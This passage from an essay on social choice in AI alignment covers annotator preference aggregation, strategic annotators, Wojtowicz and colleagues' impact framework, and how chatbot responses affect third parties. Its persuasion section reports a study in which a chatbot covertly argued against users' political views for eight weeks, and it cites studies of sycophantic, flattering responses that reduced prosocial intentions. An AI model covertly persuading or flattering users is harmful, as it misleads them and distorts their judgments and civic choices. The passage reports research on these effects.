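Even when annotators are sincere and understand the question, win rates do not determine which response does people the most good. In both of these populations, 60% of people prefer A. The numbers show how much each response is worth to a person.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1: 60% of people | 10 | 0 |
| Population 1: 40% of people | 4 | 5 |
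| Population 1: average | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Population 2: 60% of people | 5 | 4 |
| Population 2: 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Population 2: average | 3.0 | 6.4 |

A is better on average in the first population and B in the second, but both populations produce the same comparisons. So no rule that uses only win rates can choose the better response in both.

People make fewer random mistakes when they care more, so their mistakes partly reveal how strong their preferences are. But the logistic curve flattens out, so doubling a person's preference for B from three points to six raises the chance that they choose it only from 95% to 99.8%. Halpern and colleagues explain that average win rates reliably identify the better response only if the chance of choosing it rises linearly with the difference in value.

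A supporter of majority rule can reply that a vote isn't supposed to measure welfare. That position is coherent, but a developer who claims that a higher score means more benefit to users can't consistently hold it. Choices also record what people like at the moment. In PRISM-X, each extra point of flattery and undue agreement on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after the researchers accounted for length and other traits.

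One comparison per person also hides how benefits are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Nash welfare, a measure that favors equality, multiplies people's values together. For two people, it gives 4 for the equal response and 3 for the unequal one. Annotators would split evenly between these responses, but they would also split evenly if both were worth 2 to everyone and they chose at random. In that second case, it wouldn't matter which response the model gave. A developer with one comparison from each annotator couldn't tell the two cases apart, even with a million annotators.

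### Richer questions

A second comparison from the same person can help distinguish indifference from firm disagreement. Suppose annotators choose between a direct and a cautious answer to each of two prompts. If nobody has a preference, each of the four combinations of choices appears 25% of the time. If half the population firmly wants directness and the other half caution, half choose the direct answer twice and half choose the cautious answer twice. Work that Halpern and colleagues review shows that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotator types.

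This requires each person's preference to carry over from one prompt to the next, as it does if they always score responses with the same weights on the same features. People who want direct medical advice but cautious legal advice would break that assumption. If annotators never make mistakes, their choices reveal only the relative sizes of their weights, not how much they care overall. The developer then has to choose a convention, such as giving everyone's weights the same total size.

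Annotators could also be asked to pick the best of three responses. This would distinguish the two populations from the earlier discussion of proportionality, whose pairwise comparisons are all ties. The population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would never pick B, and the one split between B, A, C and C, A, B would never pick A. In one model of choice, best-of-three questions recover nearly all the information about people's preferences. The model assumes that choices from two options and from three depend on the same underlying values. That assumption needs testing, because Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research in which irrelevant options and the order of presentation changed people's choices.

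Developers can record response times at no extra cost. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference and a slow one a close call, so the times could show that the 40% who prefer B care much more than the 60% who prefer A. This works only if people decide faster when their preferences are stronger and the developer can separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading. A fast answer can also come from a careless annotator or a short text.

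Ratings let people report the strength of their preferences directly, but one person's 70 may be another's 90. PRISM acknowledges that its slider scores are noisier and harder to compare between people than rankings. In PRISM-X, participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Money provides a common unit, but a dollar means less to a rich participant than to a poor one, and these bids were hypothetical.

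### Annotators who answer strategically

All these methods assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the trained model. In one example, two annotators score responses on two features, say detail and warmth. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response a has 0.5 of each, while response b has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

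| | Reported weights of annotator 1 | Total score of a | Total score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | detail 1, warmth 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strategic | detail 1, warmth −1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first annotator pretends to dislike warmth, which makes b win and raises their own benefit from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's benefit falls from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case eliminate almost all achievable welfare. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about, so honest labels don't offset the exaggeration.

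With k annotators, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that almost all such methods either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options. Suppose a method always follows one of ten annotators, whose favorite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. If another response is worth nearly 1 to all ten, the method loses about 90% of the achievable welfare.

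They also propose a cheaper, approximate protection. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature to limit exaggeration, as in the earlier rating example, and trains on a cautious estimate of the result. With n labels per annotator and d features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halve it. The loss of welfare is of the order

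√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

up to logarithmic factors and a term for how well the data cover the possible responses. The developer therefore needs many annotators and many labels from each.

The guarantee also requires that scores be linear and that the model be able to vary each feature without changing the others, which is doubtful for qualities like detail and brevity. And it relies on the median being close to the average. If four annotators give a feature no weight and a fifth gives it a weight of 10, the average is 2 but the median is 0. Using the median to protect against exaggeration therefore also removes the influence of an annotator who honestly cares a lot about the feature.

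Dai and Fleisig worry less about strategic answers when there are very many alternatives or when the outcome is a score instead of a winner. They cite a result on simpler models that sort items into two classes, which found that about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the output substantially. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems because a lone annotator among thousands usually has little influence and doesn't know how the others will answer.

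Their reasoning is weaker for narrow topics. A reward model extends judgments through shared features, so a false pattern in a few labels can affect many unseen responses. If only 30 annotators judge answers about a small country's politics, three dishonest ones make up 10%. Repeating the questions would not expose them, because someone who lies consistently gives the same answers each time, as someone with a firm opinion would.

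## Dispute two: whether one person's responses concern everyone

Even if developers knew why annotators disagree, they might not have to resolve the disagreement. If a response matters only to its reader, each user can get the response they prefer, and there is little to vote on. If it also affects other people, those people have some claim to a say in it.

### Three requests

Suppose Anna and Ben each ask a chatbot how to poach an egg. Anna wants a short list of steps, Ben wants jokes and encouragement, and neither answer affects the other person. If a user instead asks whether the government should pay everyone a basic income, the answer may influence that user's vote, and the election result affects everyone. If a charity's AI agent has to decide which of two shelters gets the last van of donated food, its decision determines which shelter's residents eat, no matter who typed the request.

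The difference can be written as a formula. Let a_j be the response that user j gets. Person i's total benefit is then

U_i = v_i(a_i) + Σ e_ij(a_j), summing over every user j other than i

where v_i is the value of i's own response and e_ij is the effect on i of the response to j. For the egg, every e_ij is zero. For the food, these effects are nearly all that matters. For the political question each one is tiny, but there are a great many of them. If a slanted answer is worth 1 to the reader who enjoys it and costs each of 10 million citizens 0.0000002, the total cost is 2, although no citizen would notice their share.

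These effects could also include people's dislike of what strangers read, such as Anna's wish to keep crude jokes from Ben. A supporter of personalization can refuse to count such wishes and still count effects on votes and food.

Gârbacea's bounded personalization lets a model's behavior vary where its effects fall mainly on the user. The topic of a request is an unreliable guide to whom the response will affect. In experiments on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering responses reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in a hypothetical conversation and 10% in a live one. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering responses higher and trusted the model more. Flattering advice about a quarrel can harm the other person even when the request seems private, and the user's rating doesn't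 measure that harm.

### One model for everyone

Users may also share the model even if they don't share its responses. A developer that trains a single model picks one policy for everybody, so the policy resembles a social state more closely than any response does. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* covers all the company's mainline, general-access models. Some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it, which shows that a company can make exceptions.

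One reply is that developers choose whether users share a model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters on a single graphics chip. If a developer can cheaply offer both brisk and jokey recipes, having only one model is a poor reason to hold a vote on tone.

Political responses are a harder case, because outsiders can audit one model more easily than millions of variants and public debate needs some common information. Gârbacea answers that today's shared models already behave inconsistently. But users would probably choose models that share their politics if they could. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning fact-checking chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Those choices suited the participants, but that doesn't show that they suit everyone else.

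### From a trained model to each person's welfare

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give the strongest formal reply to the claim that text is unlike a social state. They consider how a model's overall behavior affects each person, rather than treating responses as the alternatives.

In their setting, each query z offers two actions, and α_z is the list of the first action's features minus the second's. Person n has weights θ_n, so the first action is better for n by α_z · θ_n. A model with parameters θ chooses the first action with probability σ(α_z · θ). Compared with tossing a coin, person n gains on average

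U_n(θ) = E[(α_z · θ_n) · (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)]

where E is the average over the queries that the deployed model will face. Since θ_n is the same for every query, it can move outside the average:

U_n(θ) = θ_n · ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = E[α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)]

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ(θ) the model's impact. It has one number per feature, which measures how much more of that feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. The impact is the same for everyone, and people differ only in how they value it.

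Suppose the food agent faces two kinds of decision equally often. In case 1, the needier shelter scores two points higher on need and one point lower on closeness than the other shelter. In case 2, it scores one point higher on need and two points lower on closeness. Anna gives need a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1, and Ben does the reverse.

| The agent's behavior | Impact (need, closeness) | Anna's welfare | Ben's welfare |
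|---|---|---|---|
| Always the needier shelter | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Always the closer shelter | (−0.75, 0.75) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Needier in case 1, closer in case 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss every time | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

According to the main theorem, the possible impacts fill a convex shape with flat sides, and exactly one setting of the parameters produces each impact inside it, ignoring parameter changes that affect no query. A model can get as close as desired to the edges and corners, which represent behavior without randomness. A developer can therefore choose the consequences for people and then work back to the parameters, which makes alignment a linear social choice problem with impacts as the alternatives. Average welfare is highest at the point farthest in the direction of the average weights. Here those weights are 2 and 2, which selects the compromise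 in the third row.

This deals with several objections to aggregating preferences over text, because nobody has to list all possible responses, and two different models that have the same impact are equally good for everyone. But the formula gives every person a stake in the same queries. That makes sense if people care about all the model's decisions, or if they each ask a similar mix of questions and have to share one model.

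The formula can also describe purely private responses. If "briskness for Anna" and "briskness for Ben" are separate features, Anna can put no weight on Ben's, and one model can satisfy both. If briskness is a single feature, any change that benefits one of them harms the other. The choice of features, rather than the mathematics, therefore determines whether a response concerns everyone.

### Random dictators and limits on harm

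Economists call the rule of following one person picked by lottery a random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, since a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, exactly or as nearly as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

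They also show that ordinary RLHF does something similar. If training and deployment involve the same mix of queries, the trained model gives each person the same average welfare as a procedure that answers each query by asking a randomly drawn annotator. This follows from the same balance between predicted and actual choices that makes Bradley-Terry training a Borda count. If each annotator always makes the same choice when shown the same responses, and each supplies the same share of the labels on every query, the result is a random dictatorship. These results apply to a model that chooses responses with the probabilities its scores predict, but developers often optimize the scores much harder than that.

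The lottery does badly for the food agent. It follows Anna half the time and Ben half the time, so each gets an average of zero, although the compromise would give each 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare. If Anna and Ben instead make random mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they choose less consistently when they care less, and RLHF gives each of them 0.26. But they can then gain by exaggerating their preferences. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots but would probably matter more as AI makes more consequential decisions.

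The developer can use the same representation to limit harm by maximizing average welfare while requiring θ_n · ψ to be at least some floor b_n for every person n. Suppose nine people share Anna's weights and one has Ben's. Without a floor, the agent always picks the needier shelter, which gives the nine 1.5 each and Ben −1.5, for an average of 1.2. With a floor of zero, the agent still always picks the needier shelter in case 1, but does so only 40% of the time in case 2. Ben then gets 0, the others get 1.2 each, and the average falls to 1.08. Raising Ben's weight in the average from 0.10 to 0.18 would justify the same choice.

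A floor of zero is always achievable, because a coin toss gives everyone zero. But it protects people only weakly, because someone who fares much worse than under the current rule still counts as unharmed if a coin toss would have been even worse for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors.

### Kidneys, food, chatbot responses and trolleys

They applied these methods to four sets of human choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given five features such as years on the waiting list. In the second, 19 people connected with a food-rescue program each made 45 choices between recipients. In the third, 2,387 annotators chose the chatbot responses they preferred, which the researchers described using 15 features. In the fourth, people chose which of two groups of characters to save in trolley problems.

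The table shows how much of the best possible average welfare a random dictatorship loses, and the average gap between the majority's and minority's vote shares. The last two columns show how often a linear and a quadratic model of each person correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Linear accuracy | Quadratic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
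| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% | 58.6% |

People mostly agreed about which features count in favor of a patient or a food recipient, but differed about how much. In the other two sets, they disagreed more about whether a feature counts for or against. The welfare-maximizing model, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some chatbot annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop.

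If the 26% loss for chatbot responses describes people who ask similar questions and have to share a model, personalization could avoid it. Nothing similar would help with kidneys, since only one of the two patients gets the organ.

The researchers also estimated how much including one person's data changes another person's welfare. They made two estimates, each from a different half of everyone's choices. The two correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for trolley problems, so it is still hard to tell whose participation harms whom for chatbots.

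### What the features assume

The linear model did surprisingly well against the quadratic one, which lets the value of a feature level off or accelerate. This is weaker evidence for linear preferences than it seems, because a more flexible model tends to fit noise when there are only 45 to 69 choices per person. The quadratic model clearly won only on kidneys, where each person had made about 480 choices, and it improved predictions for 56 of the 77 people tested. On trolley problems, even the linear model predicted poorly. Its average log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 1.005, whereas predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. The welfare figures for trolley problems are therefore based on unreliable estimates.

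Still, treating quadratic preferences as linear reduced welfare by only 1.1% for kidneys and at most 4.0% elsewhere. Linearity seems a reasonable simplification for decisions about attributes that everyone can read on a form.

Every reader understands eight years on a waiting list the same way, but two people can interpret the same advice from a chatbot differently, as with the earlier reply about feeling better. The framework gives each response one list of features for all readers, so when people disagree because they interpreted a response differently, the fitted model will represent the disagreement as a difference in how they weight the features. It may then mispredict what they think of the next response.

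The assumption that a short list of shared features captures what people care about rules out preferences based on private readings. Linearity alone does not. If every pair of prompt and response had its own feature, any preferences would be linear, including those based on private readings, but a judgment of one text would provide no information about another. Assuming shared features makes it possible to combine preferences, but it takes the problem of meaning as already solved.

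Wojtowicz and colleagues partly concede this in their revision. In the first version, they called the complexity of applying social choice to AI models "an artifact of the parameterization". In the later version, they limit that claim to the linear model and add that if the features omit something people care about, the guarantees hold only for an approximation. They do not claim that 15 features are enough.

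Features that people can read and correct would help. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes each feature in plain language. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 people each, these features improved predictions of people's choices, and letting participants edit their own profiles improved the predictions further. Editing can correct a wrong inference about someone, but two people who both ask for "respectful" responses may still have different responses in mind.

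### Persuasion on political questions

A political answer concerns other people mainly if it changes what the reader does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots argued for real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots did more to mobilize supporters than to convert opponents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes of opinion can also last, with 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remaining a month later.

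These participants were paid to talk politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

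The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic discussion. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to raise the topic had over twice as many exchanges about it, but changed their views no more than other users did. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

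This is the best evidence so far that a covert instruction has little effect, though it covers only one issue, which few people feel strongly about. Small effects can still matter when a model pushes everyone in the same direction. If 30% of voters used such a chatbot and it lowered their support for the winning side by one percentage point, a result of 50.2% to 49.8% would be reversed.

Influence is not always harmful. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with language models. Their average changes in opinion correlated with those in deliberative polls, where people study and debate a question before answering again. Participants rated the six models quite differently, but the models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of how much a model influences people.

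### Sameness of writing and opinion

Writing with a language model can benefit each writer while leaving readers with less variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies that found this pattern. In one, stories written with ideas from a model were individually better but more similar to each other. Another analyzed 880,000 texts and found that writing with language models kept the core content but made the style more uniform.

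*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in opinions. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. The nearly 70% rise in neutral essays that Gârbacea cites comes from the participants who relied heavily on the model. But the participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more.

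A comparison of revisions avoids that problem. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. When students revised their essays after expert feedback, they made small changes in various directions. Three language models given the same feedback made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and they changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

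Such comparisons often rely on embeddings, which can exaggerate sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a prominent claim that models respond to open-ended prompts almost identically. They found that between 20% and 32% of response pairs with different ideas exceeded the original study's threshold for sameness. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that a common similarity measure responds first to length. The loss of variety is probably real but smaller than the most striking figures suggest.

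This effect on others is an argument against a single shared response. A fairer vote on the best style would still produce one style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers and an assistant influence each other over time, and treats whether writers share one assistant or each have their own as a separate design choice.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found an effect on peer review. Language models had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a large machine learning conference in 2026, and the scores in these reviews were a point higher on average. Reviewers who use models may be more lenient anyway, so the models may not have caused the whole difference. But if places are limited, a generous review of one paper can keep another out, even though the reviewer only wanted help with writing.

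### What would settle each case

For the cooking explanation, researchers could ask users whether they would accept a slightly worse tone in their own responses if strangers then had to get the tone those users prefer. If hardly anyone would, and the style of recipes doesn't spread into other writing, users have no collective decision to make about tone.

The political question needs a longer experiment. With users' consent, a developer could randomly assign groups to receive one shared answer, a range of views, or answers that match each user's outlook, and follow them for several months. Researchers would track opinions, voting and the variety of arguments people make. If the groups stayed alike, users could choose for themselves which kind of answer to receive. If the groups diverged, that choice would affect other citizens too, but people would still have to judge whether the change was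 for the worse and which kind of answer to prefer.

Researchers don't need an experiment to show that who gets a kidney or a van of food matters to people who never typed a request. The dispute in these cases is about whom the agent should serve. A hospital's agent needs a rule that patients and the public can accept, while a customer's agent that books the last table in a restaurant may reasonably favor its customer, as a human assistant would. Researchers could compare how the worst-off people fare when personal agents compete and when all agents follow a common rule. Impact calculations are most useful for this kind of request, because the relevant features are mostly facts that everyone interprets the same way.
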